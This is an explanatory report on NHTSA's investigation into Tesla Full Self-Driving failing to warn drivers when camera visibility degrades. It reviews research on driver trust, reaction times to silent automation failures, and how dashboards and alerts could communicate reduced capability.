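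Critics reply that radar can detect what the cameras miss. Jalopnik argues that fog, dust and glare have little effect on radar or lidar. That is broadly true of radar but not of lidar, which fog impairs much as it impairs a camera. The critics' best evidence is NHTSA's finding that the system lost track of vehicles ahead or failed to detect them, because car radar is good at measuring the distance to a vehicle ahead. If radar detected a vehicle where the camera showed an empty road, the software could also use the mismatch as a sign that the camera may be wrong.

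Radar might not have prevented all nine crashes. A pedestrian reflects radio waves much more weakly than a car does, and Ford says its radar-based cruise control is less able to detect stopped vehicles when the camera is blocked. 凤凰网科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese article based on Electrek's coverage, cites earlier reports that Tesla engineers had warned of rain and sun blinding the cameras and that Musk overruled them. It adds that Musk later wrote privately that high-resolution radar with vision would be better than vision alone, but held that no satisfactory radar was available. These claims are third-hand, so they are weak evidence without the original messages.

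Tesla could provide better evidence than either side has published. It switched off the radar in older cars through a software update, so the same cars drove with radar and later without it. NHTSA has asked for any validation Tesla did in reduced visibility before and after the 2021 change, and for any comparisons between configurations. A before-and-after comparison would have to account for changes to the driving software over the same period.

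### Tesla's reply and the newest software

Tesla had to respond fully by 12 August 2026 or risk penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. On 5 August the company asked for more time on eight requests, and NHTSA agreed the next day. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for the material on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting, the individual crashes, the list of driver alerts and the reduction of false braking. The answers on mileage, public statements, the yellow alert and the detector's error counts were still due in August.

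No reply from Tesla appears to have become public by early December 2026, but the company may have answered confidentially. In a 2021 investigation of Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, Tesla asked NHTSA to treat its whole submission as confidential, according to InsideEVs. The July letter allows it to request confidentiality again.

Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published after a crash in mid-October, treats the engineering analysis as still open, and there was no sign of a closure or a related recall by early December. Tesla's August 2026 recall of nearly 3 million vehicles is separate from this case, which covers 3.2 million. It concerns doors that may be hard to open after a crash, according to *Tesla recalls nearly 3M vehicles over doors* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

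Tesla has kept changing the software. Its December 2024 notes for FSD version 13.2.1 mentioned better camera cleaning and handling of blocked views. Version 15 began reaching customers on 21 November 2026. The release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) list improved speed control in "inclement weather" and better avoidance of deep standing water. Both changes affect how the car drives, and neither would alert the driver when the cameras' view gets worse. The same notes describe less strict monitoring of the driver's attention in the faster driving profiles, which makes a timely alert more important.

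Version 15 also changes what the driver sees on the screen. The old display drew the cars, lanes and objects that FSD had detected, so a driver could notice a problem if a car was missing. The new one, Reality View, is a realistic video that the driving network generates, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), from the motoring site paultan.org. A generated scene could look complete even when the cameras are seeing little. Tesla would have to test whether this happens in fog. NHTSA has asked for recreations of the display just before each of the nine crashes, but all nine predate Reality View.

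### How much can nine crashes prove?

Nine crashes are enough to show a regulator that a failure occurs, even without a crash rate. FSD has driven into poor visibility more than once, in different places, without alerting the driver in time. By Tesla's own analysis, the update would not have addressed every case.

The nine crashes can't show how often the detector fails, because in all of them the system reported the degradation too late or not at all. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many times FSD met fog, alerted the driver in time and handed over without incident. Nine crashes could occur with a detector sensitivity of 50% or 99%, depending on how much FSD driving takes place in fog, dust and glare.

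Suppose, for illustration, that FSD covered 5 billion miles over the period. If 0.1% of those miles were in badly reduced visibility, the nine crashes amount to one every 560,000 miles in those conditions. If 5% were, they amount to one every 28 million miles. Chance adds uncertainty too, since a count of nine is compatible with a long-run average of about 4 to 17 crashes over the same amount of driving. Some crashes may also have gone unreported, which would make the true number higher.

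Crash counts also depend on how much the system is used, as well as how risky it is. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. By Tesla's own count, active FSD subscriptions rose from 1.04 million to 1.74 million between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026 (Teslarati, *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for*, 2026). With that much growth, crashes would probably rise even if FSD were getting safer per mile.

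As evidence of FSD's safety, Tesla prefers to cite the distance driven between major collisions, meaning crashes that set off an airbag. Its October 2026 figures, which nobody has independently audited, are 6.0 million miles with FSD engaged, 2.0 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features, and 660,000 for the average US driver. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) notes that independent researchers consider the comparison with other Teslas fairer. That comparison reduces the claimed advantage from about nine times to three. In a June letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and called the analysis behind Tesla's safety claims "weak and misleading".

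Even an accurate average crash rate can hide a high risk in fog. If 1% of driving takes place in poor visibility and the crash rate there is 20 times higher than elsewhere, the overall rate rises by only 19%. FSD could therefore be safer than manual driving over a year and still be dangerous on a dusty road at sunset. FSD also gets credit in Tesla's figures for crashes that the supervising driver prevented. The figures don't match NHTSA's count, which includes crashes with only minor property damage. NHTSA also counts any crash in which FSD was engaged within 15 seconds of the start, while Tesla uses 5 seconds.

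NHTSA has asked Tesla for some of the missing exposure data, namely its monthly mileage in each driving mode from July 2024 onward. That period begins after the crashes in Rimrock, Nipton and Red Mills, and NHTSA didn't ask for the mileage to be broken down by weather or visibility. To estimate the risk in fog, it would have to combine the mileage with weather records or with logs of when the cameras were degraded. The logs would be more precise, but they would omit every mile on which the detector missed the degradation.

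## What does silence do to drivers' trust and reactions?

NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine Tesla crashes may not have known that the system was impaired. Drivers' beliefs about whether the system is working depend largely on how the car behaved on earlier drives. Psychologists study these beliefs as trust in automation, and have measured how quickly people react when a system they rely on stops working without an alert.

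### Trust that matches the conditions

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), on which much of this research builds, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Too much trust leads to misuse, such as leaving lane centring to steer through heavy spray, and too little leads to disuse, such as avoiding it on dry motorways after one bad experience on a wet night. In Lee and See's account, appropriate trust depends on calibration, resolution and specificity.

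A driver's trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. If lane centring can hold the lane in 80% of minutes in heavy rain, a driver who expects 99% trusts it too much, and one who expects 30% trusts it too little.

Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. Suppose the system copes in 99% of minutes in the dry, 95% in daytime rain and 60% on wet nights with worn lane markings. For a driver who spends 90%, 8% and 2% of their time in those conditions, the system copes in 98% of minutes overall. If they always expect 98%, they are right on average, but on those wet nights they overestimate the system by 38 percentage points.

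The specificity of trust is how far a driver's trust attaches to one function at one time. Radar-based cruise control often keeps working in rain that hides the lane lines. A driver who trusts the car as a whole may take the steady gap to the lorry ahead as a sign that the steering is fine too. Trust that is specific in time would fall when the car enters the lorry's spray and recover once it is past.

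*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes calibrated trust as the ideal, where trust exactly matches what the system can do and how it performs. Drivers can't get close to that without information about performance. For lane perception, their main source is a dashboard status that missed about half of the degraded seconds in the recordings described earlier.

### What drivers learn from uneventful trips

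Imagine a driver who makes 50 wet trips with lane centring on. On 10 of them the camera loses the lane for a while, but each time the driver happens to be steering, or the road is straight and the lines soon return. No alert sounds. A simple estimate of the chance of trouble on the next trip, after n trips with f noticed failures, is

(f + 1) / (n + 2)

The driver has noticed none of the failures, so the estimate is 1/52, or about 2%. With an alert on each of the 10 trips, it would have been 11/52, or about 21%. The driver reasons correctly but is missing 10 observations. On the 51st trip the icon is green again, and the driver can't tell that trip from the others.

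*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) cites two findings about how drivers change as they use partial automation, though neither is specifically about rain. In a long-term study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, drivers took their hands off the wheel more often as they got used to the automation. In a survey of Tesla owners, the owners trusted the system more over time and came to overestimate it.

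Few owners seem to learn the weather limits from the manual. Paula and colleagues cite a survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety in which 90% of participants regularly used partial automation without knowing or understanding the limits in the manual. The figure is second-hand and covers limits in general, so it is only rough evidence of what owners know about rain.

Drivers may forget what they do read about a system's limits. Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave 51 people a correct, an incomplete or an incorrect description of adaptive cruise control, then had them drive with it in a simulator three times over six weeks. The drivers tended to forget limits they had read about but never encountered. Failures did little damage to their trust if they knew about them beforehand. This suggests that an owner who reads the warning about rain in June and has no trouble until November may have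 forgotten it by then.

### Waiting for the car to brake

Drivers can quickly correct their expectations after they notice a failure. Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, tested this in a moving-base simulator in Gothenburg. Forty-nine drivers followed a white van at 100 km/h. In the first drive, they had ordinary cruise control and always had to brake for the van themselves. In the second, adaptive cruise control kept a 2.5-second gap. The van braked six times, and the car silently failed to respond the third and sixth times.

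The drivers braked significantly later when adaptive cruise control failed than they had with ordinary cruise control, but they braked sooner at the second failure than at the first. Everyone did the two drives in the same order, so tiredness may have added to the delay. However, by then they had also had six chances to practise braking for the van, which may have reduced it.

Afterwards, 27 drivers said they realised something was wrong because the car did not brake as they expected, and 12 because the gap shrank too much. Nine noticed no failure. They presumably braked and carried on, which is safe enough, but they learned nothing about the system even from two complete failures to brake.

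Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues modelled the delay as a build-up of evidence, A, that the driver needs to act. Leaving out random noise, it grows as

dA/dt = kε − m

The driver brakes when A reaches 1. ε is the difference between the looming the driver sees from the van and the looming the driver expects, k is how strongly the driver responds to that difference, and m is a small correction for other evidence. Looming is roughly the closing speed divided by the gap. With ordinary cruise control the driver expects no help, so all the looming counts as evidence.

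The model can explain the slower response in two ways. Drivers may expect the car to brake and subtract the looming they would see if it were braking normally, or they may be less alert, which lowers k. The lower-k version fitted the data somewhat better, though it needed an extra parameter. The drivers' remarks, however, point towards expectation, and both effects could occur together.

The size of the delay follows from the fitted values of k, which were 4.8 for ordinary cruise control and 1.6 for adaptive cruise control in the lower-alertness version. If the driver expects no looming, the accumulated evidence is k·ln(D₀/D) − mt, where D₀ is the original gap and D is the gap after t seconds. When the van brakes at 3.5 metres per second squared, the driver using ordinary cruise control responds after about 2.8 seconds, when the gap has shrunk by a fifth. The driver using adaptive cruise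 control responds after about 4.5 seconds, when the gap has shrunk by half.

Drivers' general trust may matter less here than what they expect this particular car to do. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, found that drivers' trust in the system did not affect how they reacted when it failed, but their mental model of it did. A driver could therefore be wary of automation in general and still wait for this car to brake because it always has before.

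### Less than two seconds to the line

Steering failures allow less time. Take a car at 27 metres a second (97 km/h) with 0.9 metres between its wheels and the marking. If it drifts at an angle of 1 degree, it reaches the marking in

t = d / (v·sin α) = 0.9 / (27 × 0.0175) ≈ 1.9 s

This drift is somewhat faster than the one in the motorway example at the start. Once the driver steers, a sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second squared stops the drift in about a quarter of a second, during which the car moves about another 6 centimetres sideways. The driver therefore has about 1.8 seconds to notice the drift and start steering back.

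In a bend, the car will leave its lane without any steering error if it stops turning. This takes √(2Rd)/v, where R is the radius of the bend. On a motorway bend with a radius of 2,000 metres, taken at 113 km/h, the time is again about 1.9 seconds. On a rural bend with a radius of 500 metres, taken at 97 km/h, it is 1.1 seconds.

In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) measured how reactions depend on this time budget. They analysed data from 19 of the 20 staff and students they recruited at the University of Leeds. In a fixed-base simulator, an automated car drove round a tight bend at about 29 km/h while the participant rested their hands loosely on the wheel. Some seconds into each trial, the software added a constant steering error, which varied between trials from barely noticeable to urgent. The participant took over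 by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

On average, the time left before the car would leave the lane was

time left = 0.33 + 0.36 × time budget

so the reaction time was 0.64 × budget − 0.33. With a budget of 4.7 seconds, drivers took about 2.7 seconds to react and had 2.0 left. With a budget of 1.9 seconds, a little below the shortest that Mole and colleagues tested, the formula gives a reaction time of 0.9 seconds with 1.0 left. A gentle drift leaves more margin, but drivers also take longer to notice it. This may be why, in an experiment by de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, drivers reacted quickly to a braking car or a crossing pedestrian but often missed an automation failure when their own car was moving slowly.

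Half of the Leeds trials added a listening task, in which participants pressed a button when they heard certain letters. The task slowed their reactions by about 0.2 seconds in the failures that Mole and colleagues repeated most often. It also made their first steering movement about 12% smaller for a given margin at takeover. Participants left the road only nine times. From the spread of the results, Mole and colleagues predicted that, with a two-second budget, drivers would not recover in time in 1.3% of failures without the listening task and 4.4% with it.

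These people knew a failure was coming, because every trial had one. Mole and colleagues cite an estimate that drivers facing an unexpected takeover react about a second slower than those who have experienced one before. When they added a second to the reaction times in their model, the car ended up outside the lane in more than 75% of failures on typical motorway and rural bends.

Paula and colleagues gave drivers something closer to a real surprise. They modelled their simulation on road tests in which a Volkswagen and a Tesla had drifted over the centre line in tight curves. After nearly 9 kilometres of faultless driving, the simulated car ran wide in a bend with oncoming traffic. Of 32 drivers, 31 had the system on, and all 31 crossed into the oncoming lane. They recognised the problem only when the car was at or near the line. A warning appeared about a third of a second after the car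 crossed, too late to prompt any of them.

Twenty-nine of the 31 drivers had their hands off the wheel. They took an average of 0.44 seconds to put them back, a step that a driver who is already steering doesn't need. The oncoming car was 2.75 seconds away when the drivers crossed the line, and they spent an average of 1.9 seconds in its lane.

Paula and colleagues also report an experiment by Shen and others in which a sudden crosswind pushed the car towards the oncoming lane. Drivers took an average of 0.69 seconds to react by steering when driving manually and 1.27 seconds when using partial automation.

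| Driver | Reaction time | Left of 1.9 s |
|---|---|---|
| Shen: steering manually | 0.69 s | 1.2 s |
| Mole: supervising, expecting a failure (calculated) | 0.9 s | 1.0 s |
| Shen: supervising partial automation | 1.27 s | 0.6 s |
| Paula: supervising, surprised, mostly hands off | 1.18–1.74 s | None, as timing starts at the line |

The rows measure slightly different things. For instance, Paula and colleagues' range includes the time drivers took to turn the wheel as far as they needed. Averages also don't show the slow reactions, which cause the lane departures. Shen's reaction times with partial automation had a standard deviation of 0.61 seconds. If they followed a bell curve, about 19% would exceed the 1.8 seconds available, compared with practically none in manual driving.

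### Drivers who watched and still crashed

If inattention caused the delay, reminding drivers to watch the road should remove it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) tested this in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. After about 30 minutes of highly reliable automation, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. The driver had to steer or brake because the automation would not.

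The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still hit the object while looking straight at it. With a sample of this size, the true rate could be from about 19% to 39%. Some of these drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it.

According to *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. The car had performed well for half an hour, which gave them reason to think it would handle the object. The setting may have exaggerated the effect, since people on a test track may assume that nobody would let them come to harm. The test also used a sudden obstacle, whereas a car that loses the lane in rain often drifts gradually. But a driver who expects the steering to correct itself has a similar reason to wait, even though the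 car is less than two seconds from the lane line.

### Can't the driver see the rain?

A sceptic could say that none of this makes silence a failure, because drivers can see heavy rain for themselves, Level 2 makes them responsible at every moment, and manuals list rain among the limits. A sensible driver slows down and grips the wheel more firmly. Slowing from 97 to 70 km/h lengthens the 1.9 seconds to about 2.7, and having hands already on the wheel saves nearly half a second.

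The recordings of real driving that Yang and colleagues analysed give this view some support. Drivers were in control in 78% of silent seconds, compared with 48% of seconds when the status and the second camera both detected the lane. But most of the steering in silent seconds was in sharp turns, so the comparison doesn't show that drivers had noticed the camera was performing poorly.

Drivers can also tell little about what the camera can see by looking at the rain, because worn lines on a drizzly night can be harder for it to detect than good lines in a daytime downpour. A driver who switched lane centring off in every shower would usually be switching off a system that worked, while one who judged by how hard it was raining would leave it on in some of the worst conditions. To achieve Lee and See's resolution, drivers need information that they can't see through the windscreen.

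Evidence is mixed on whether knowing a system's limits helps drivers react. In Paula and colleagues' experiment, the 16 drivers with experience of driver assistance also read a sheet on the system's limits, based on Volkswagen and Tesla manuals. They reacted no faster than the other 16 and spent just as long in the oncoming lane. In a second scenario, the car braked hard for no reason with a lorry behind it. The sheet had explained that pressing the accelerator would override the braking, yet 25 of the 32 drivers, including many who had read it, did not press it in time. However, Paula and colleagues cite an earlier study in which drivers who knew the limits and had experience with the system braked about as quickly as in manual driving.

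Courts generally agree with the sceptic. Paula and colleagues explain that accident experts currently assume drivers react as fast as they do in manual driving, even if the car was steering itself. For steering in an urgent and surprising situation, that means 0.6 to 1.2 seconds. They argue that this standard needs rethinking because the drivers in their study could not meet it, although a court might answer that drivers with their hands off the wheel had chosen to react slowly.

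The sceptic is right that drivers have a duty to supervise, even when the car is silent. But that duty doesn't make them react faster, and the sceptic's advice to slow down and hold the wheel more firmly is easier to follow when drivers know that the camera has lost the lane lines. An accurate status also seems unlikely to make drivers any less responsible.

### Would drivers start waiting for the warning?

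If the car reliably warns of degraded sensing, however, drivers may stop checking for themselves and treat the absence of a warning as proof that the system is working well. A related problem, which researchers call the irony of automation, is that the better a system performs, the less attention people pay and the less able they are to take over.

Drivers adapt to prompts. Paula and colleagues simulated a system that asked drivers to touch the wheel after 15 seconds without hands, as European rules allowed. Most drivers took their hands off the wheel and had them in their laps when the car ran wide. Yang and colleagues cite research by Mueller and others in which regular users of partial automation built habits around the system's behaviour and cues. One response is not to tell drivers about a backup function, so that they don't come to rely on it. That could suit emergency steering that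 rarely acts, but it is hard to do with lane centring, which drivers can feel in the wheel all the time.

A rough calculation shows when the worry is justified. Suppose that, in a car that never gives warnings, 20% of steering failures end outside the lane. In a car that does, the figure is 2% for failures with a warning, but 40% for those without one, because the driver has come to wait for it. If the car warns of a share s of failures, the overall rate is

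0.02s + 0.40(1 − s)

The rate falls below 20% only if the system catches more than about 53% of failures. Catching 47% would raise it slightly, to 22%, while catching 80% would lower it to just under 10%. The three input rates are invented, and nobody appears to have measured them in rain. But under these assumptions, reliance is most dangerous when drivers trust a warning system that often misses failures.

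The 47% is the estimated sensitivity of the lane displays in Yang and colleagues' sample. Those displays already offer an apparent reassurance, a green icon, so keeping the present system doesn't avoid the problem. Drivers can come to rely on silence as easily as on warnings, and a car that stays silent on bad nights gives them no reason to stop. (Too many false alerts do damage of a different kind, because drivers stop believing them.)

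*Under pressure* directly compared silent and announced failures on the car's screen in a simulator. Drivers took back control more often after the announced failure than after the silent one. But the failures involved the display rather than the steering, so the result is weak evidence about whether an announcement would help a driver whose car is drifting.

### From the simulator to a wet road

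Mole and colleagues treat their predictions as a best case. Their participants were aged 20 to 32, experienced a failure in every trial and had no traffic or other visual distraction. Each of these conditions probably made reactions faster than on the road. The simulator did not move or reproduce engine or road noise, which could have slowed them, because a driver in a real car may feel or hear the drift before seeing it.

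Paula and colleagues cite studies in which drivers behaved and made decisions in simulators much as they did in real situations, but they want tests in real cars to confirm how quickly drivers steer back. The general pattern is more reliable than the exact times. Simulator drivers reacted later when supervising than when driving manually, and after half an hour in a real car, the test-track drivers hit objects they were looking at. The average reaction time, such as 0.9 or 1.5 seconds, depends much more on the speed, the task and how strongly people expect a failure.

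None of these experiments reproduced driving in rain. Rain hides the lane markings from the driver as well as the car, so the first signs of a drift are weaker and drivers could react later than they did in the experiments. Rain may also make drivers more careful, in which case they would slow down and have their hands on the wheel before anything went wrong, and could do better than the simulator results suggest. But a driver who has had 50 uneventful trips in the rain could do worse than those results suggest.

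## How should a car tell the driver that it is less capable?

A car can report reduced capability with an icon that is lit or unlit, a single warning, a warning in stages, or a continuous display such as a gauge.

### Four messages for the same burst of spray

Suppose a car rates how clearly it can see the lane, from 0 to 100. As the car approaches a lorry, the rating falls from 90 by 2.5 points a second, and at 20 lane centring can no longer detect the lines. The icon changes and the single warning sounds at 40. The staged warning starts at 70 and repeats at 40.

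| Form | What the driver learns | Time before the lines are lost | Cost in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon without sound | Whether the rating is above or below 40 | 8 s, if the driver looks | Regular glances at the dashboard |
| Single warning with a chime | The rating has just dropped below 40 | 8 s | One interruption |
| Staged warning with sounds | The rating is falling, then low | 20 s, then 8 s | Two interruptions |
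| Continuous gauge without sound | The rating and its direction | Up to 28 s, if the driver looks | Regular glances, long enough to read a level |

A driver who glances at the dashboard every 20 seconds has a 40% chance of seeing the icon change before the car loses the lane lines. To be sure of seeing it, they would have to look every 8 seconds. If each glance took a second, their eyes would be off the road about 12% of the time, and at 110 km/h the car would travel 31 metres during each glance.

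A simulator study of early adopters of adaptive cruise control, published by NHTSA, suggests that drivers respond well to alerts but have a poor understanding of the system's limits. All but one driver responded to the alerts in critical events, but only two knew that the cruise control in their own car did not detect stopped vehicles. The study proposes moving the system's icon to a more visible place.

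### A moving shape for cruise control

Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, tested a continuous display in traffic and in rain. Twenty-four people drove a fixed-base simulator, half with a 7-inch screen on the dashboard. The screen showed a yellow shape that moved down as the gap to the vehicle ahead shrank and grew as the car closed in. Dashed lines marked where the cruise control reached its braking limit of 0.28 g.

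In heavy traffic, the vehicle ahead sometimes braked harder than the cruise control could. Drivers with the display braked sooner and more often than those without it, and had no collisions. The 12 drivers without it had five. The difference in collisions is statistically significant if each collision counts as an independent event, but a few drivers could have caused all five.

In the rain, the simulated radar lost the vehicle ahead for between half a second and about five seconds at a time. The display's yellow shape faded to grey as the rain got heavier, and froze whenever the radar failed. In these conditions, the display made no significant difference to how drivers responded to failures. Seppelt and Lee concluded that the fading colour hid the freezing, which was the only sign of an actual failure.

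The rain result is weak evidence against such displays in general. Visibility in the simulator fell to as little as 10 metres, which was itself a warning to drivers. They also tended not to use cruise control in the rain, so they braked in response to only 46 failures, too few to detect anything but a large benefit.

Each 20-minute drive in the experiment contained up to 44 failures, far more than in real driving, which may have made people unusually watchful. Seppelt and Lee think they therefore underestimated the display's benefit, because drivers who rarely meet a failure rely on the system more. They also compared the display only with no display, so the results don't show whether it works better than a chime.

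*Keeping the driver in the loop* (Seppelt and Lee, 2019) compared separate warnings with continuous information about how close adaptive cruise control was to its limits, using 48 people in a driving simulator. Drivers with continuous information relied on the system more appropriately, understood it better and more often acted before a failure became urgent. This is the best direct evidence for a continuous display over separate warnings, though it concerns cruise control rather than steering.

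### Faces, bars and a heartbeat

Other researchers have shown drivers the car's uncertainty, meaning how likely it is to fail in the present situation. Two of the best-known experiments, both from 2013, had opposite effects on trust. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath lit up an icon of an uncertain-looking face in the instrument cluster when a situation was unclear. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues used seven bars to show how well the car could cope in simulated snow.

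*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) reports that the face increased the time to collision, which is how many seconds it would take two vehicles to hit each other at their present speeds. Drivers with the bars took over faster than those without, even though they spent longer looking away from the road. The face raised trust and the bars lowered it, but Helldin and colleagues argued that the lower trust was better calibrated. Average trust is a poor measure of success because a display should lower trust in a snowstorm and may reasonably raise it on a clear day.

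Kunze and colleagues measured whether drivers' trust in an automated car changed with driving conditions. Thirty-four people sat in a static simulator while a Level 3 car drove them along a motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h) for 20 minutes. They had to search for targets on a tablet while fog reduced visibility from about 1,000 metres to as little as 91. Half also saw an animated heartbeat, which rose from 50 to 140 beats a minute as the fog thickened. Near the end, the car signalled them to take over when it was 7 seconds from hitting a stopped vehicle.

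| | With heartbeat display | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Trust ratings | Fell as the fog thickened | Did not follow the fog |
| Attention in thick fog | Moved from the tablet to the road | No significant change |
| Average time to first reaction | 2.09 s | 2.36 s (difference not significant) |
| Smallest time to collision, average | 2.8 s | 1.6 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration, average | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |

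The drivers without the display could see the fog, and the researchers had told them that automated driving could fail, but neither their trust nor their attention changed with the visibility. This weakens the argument that drivers will work out the system's limits by looking through the windscreen. The display helped drivers avoid the vehicle more smoothly, but there is no clear evidence that it made them react sooner.

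However, drivers spent 12% of their time before the takeover looking at the heartbeat display. They reported putting in more effort and disliked having to keep checking it. In a Level 3 car, a driver can look at the display instead of a tablet, but at Level 2, every glance at a gauge takes attention away from the road.

The heartbeat was also never wrong, because the simulator set it directly from the visibility, which a production car cannot do. If a car's gauge detected degradation no better than the lane displays in Yang and colleagues' sample, it could show a calm 50 beats per minute in thick spray and do more harm than having no gauge.

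### Later results don't always agree

Showing uncertainty bars beside a video can be worse than showing no bars. In *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024) studied 215 people who watched entertaining videos on a head-up display in a simulated Level 3 car. They took the idea of growing bars from Helldin and colleagues and coloured the bars from green to red. One group saw the bars beside the video. A second group saw a "check environment" message in place of the video when uncertainty was high. A third group had both, and a fourth had only the video.

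The interruptions made people switch their attention between the video and the road, and worked better when the bars had given advance notice. Bars without interruptions made monitoring worse than the video alone. Gerber and colleagues measured where people looked, not how well they took over, so the result doesn't contradict the faster takeovers in Helldin's study. It does suggest that a silent gauge doesn't hold people's attention well when they have something more interesting to look at. The driver of a Level 2 car shouldn't be watching a film, but the car could clear the music or messages from its central screen.

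Studies disagree about how these displays affect trust. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) notes that Beller and Helldin reached opposite findings, and describes a further experiment in which highlighting detected objects in the driver's view improved awareness without changing trust. The display tested by Kunze and colleagues didn't raise trust in good conditions, which the face had done, or significantly speed up the takeover, which the bars had done. These were not strict replications, because the displays, tasks and failures all differed. The more consistent finding is that drivers direct their attention better when a display is hard to ignore.

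*Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Tekkesinoglu and Kunze, 2025) used an online simulation with 60 people to test an early alert before the request to take over. With the alert, participants rated themselves as better prepared and better understood why they had to take over, but switching tasks was only modestly easier. People's ratings in an online study are weak evidence of how they would steer a real car.

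Experiments also rarely last long enough for the novelty to wear off. Even in the three-day study by Jansen, Colley and colleagues, the 50 participants watched driving videos instead of driving. So it is hard to know whether drivers would still check a gauge in their second winter with the car.

### What false alerts do to belief

Drivers who get many false alerts may stop believing the true ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Suppose drivers act on an alert about as often as such alerts have turned out to be true. The sensitive detector in the earlier example caught 90% of degraded time, but only 31% of its alert time was true. Its drivers would act in

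0.90 × 0.31 ≈ 28%

of degraded time. With a stricter threshold, the same detector caught only 60%, but 86% of its alert time was true, so drivers would act in about 52%. The detector that misses more could therefore protect drivers better. The assumption is crude, since drivers may obey even a doubtful alert if all it asks is that they hold the wheel.

Drivers can also mistake a true alert for a false one. A driver who grips the wheel when the chime sounds and steers through the spray without trouble doesn't see that lane centring would have failed. If three of ten alerts are true but the driver sees evidence for only one, the system will seem right 10% of the time instead of 30%.

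Drivers who have come to rely less on a system can be slow to rely on it again. In Seppelt and Lee's first experiment, the failures got longer in the first half of each spell of rain or traffic and shorter in the second. Drivers used cruise control less in the second half than in the first, even when it was working equally well. Their caution was reasonable because they couldn't know that the worst had passed. A car should therefore also tell the driver when its capability has returned.

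### Alerts that state how likely the trouble is

An ordinary alarm makes the same sound whether the evidence is weak or strong. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz argued for likelihood alarms, which indicate how likely the problem is. The driver can then quickly check a weak alert and respond immediately to a strong one.

The false-alert example covers 100 hours of driving, including 60 minutes in degraded conditions. Its detector could give the driver a caution when its score passes the lower threshold and a warning when the score passes the stricter one.

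| | True alert time | False alert time | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alert for everything | 54 min | 119 min | 31% |
| Caution | 18 min | 113 min | 14% |
| Warning | 36 min | 6 min | 86% |

The total alert time is the same, but almost all of the false alert time is now in the caution, so drivers have good reason to believe the warning. The caution's errors do less harm if it is quiet and requires little response from the driver.

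A two-stage alert works only if the detector's scores separate good conditions from bad ones. For the lane displays in Yang and colleagues' sample, raising the stricter threshold to 98% specificity would make warnings correct about 49% of the time and cautions correct about 27% of the time. That difference would be too small to justify very different responses.

The stated likelihood must also be accurate. In *Sometimes right sometimes wrong*, a simulator study with 20 people, drivers trusted the system more and made more correct decisions about taking over when the displayed confidence matched the system's real reliability. If a dashboard showed "80%" when the real figure was 50%, it would mislead drivers more than the word "may", because a percentage looks precise.

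### Sound, colour and vibration

Sound reaches a driver whose eyes are on the road, and several experiments support adding it to a visual display. In Seppelt and Lee's 2019 study, a display combining visuals and sound worked better than either alone. Shull, Gaspar and colleagues, in *Using Human–Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Driving*, compared three stages of feedback about the car's confidence. Their findings suggest that stages with both sound and pictures may improve takeovers compared with pictures alone or no feedback.

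The sound has to be proportionate. A loud chime for a caution that is true only 14% of the time would annoy people and teach them to ignore it. A soft single tone for the caution and a more urgent repeated one for the warning would let drivers tell them apart without looking. (Tesla's removal of the chime from its "FSD Degraded" alert took away this advantage.)

Drivers can also notice vibration without looking away from the road. In *Communication of Uncertainty Information in Cooperative, Automated Driving*, a 2023 virtual-reality study with 34 people, communicating uncertainty by sound or vibration improved trust and perceived safety. However, a warning shouldn't necessarily make a driver feel safer. Many cars already vibrate the steering wheel when they cross a lane line, so using the same vibration to signal poor lane detection could make a driver correct a drift that isn't happening.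 Vibrating the seat instead would avoid that confusion.

Colour works best as an addition to sound. Gerber and colleagues drew on earlier research that recommended changes of hue and animation to show uncertainty, and their bars also grew. The change in size helps drivers who can't easily distinguish red from green. The grey shape in Seppelt and Lee's rain test shows the problem with using less colour to show more trouble. A lane icon that turns from green to grey has the same problem, because the change makes it less noticeable.

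### Cause, lost function or action?

When the driver has only a few seconds, it matters most to show them what to do. Eriksson and colleagues tested visual overlays during takeovers that required either braking or changing lane. The overlays didn't speed up the first reaction, but drivers chose the right manoeuvre more often with an arrow showing what to do or a coloured carpet on the road. The test-track crashes described earlier also support this, because those drivers crashed even though they had seen the obstacle.

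A warning that names the lost function keeps the driver from distrusting the functions that still work, and from trusting failed steering assistance because the radar is still keeping the gap to the car ahead. A general warning about "driver assistance" doesn't prevent either mistake.

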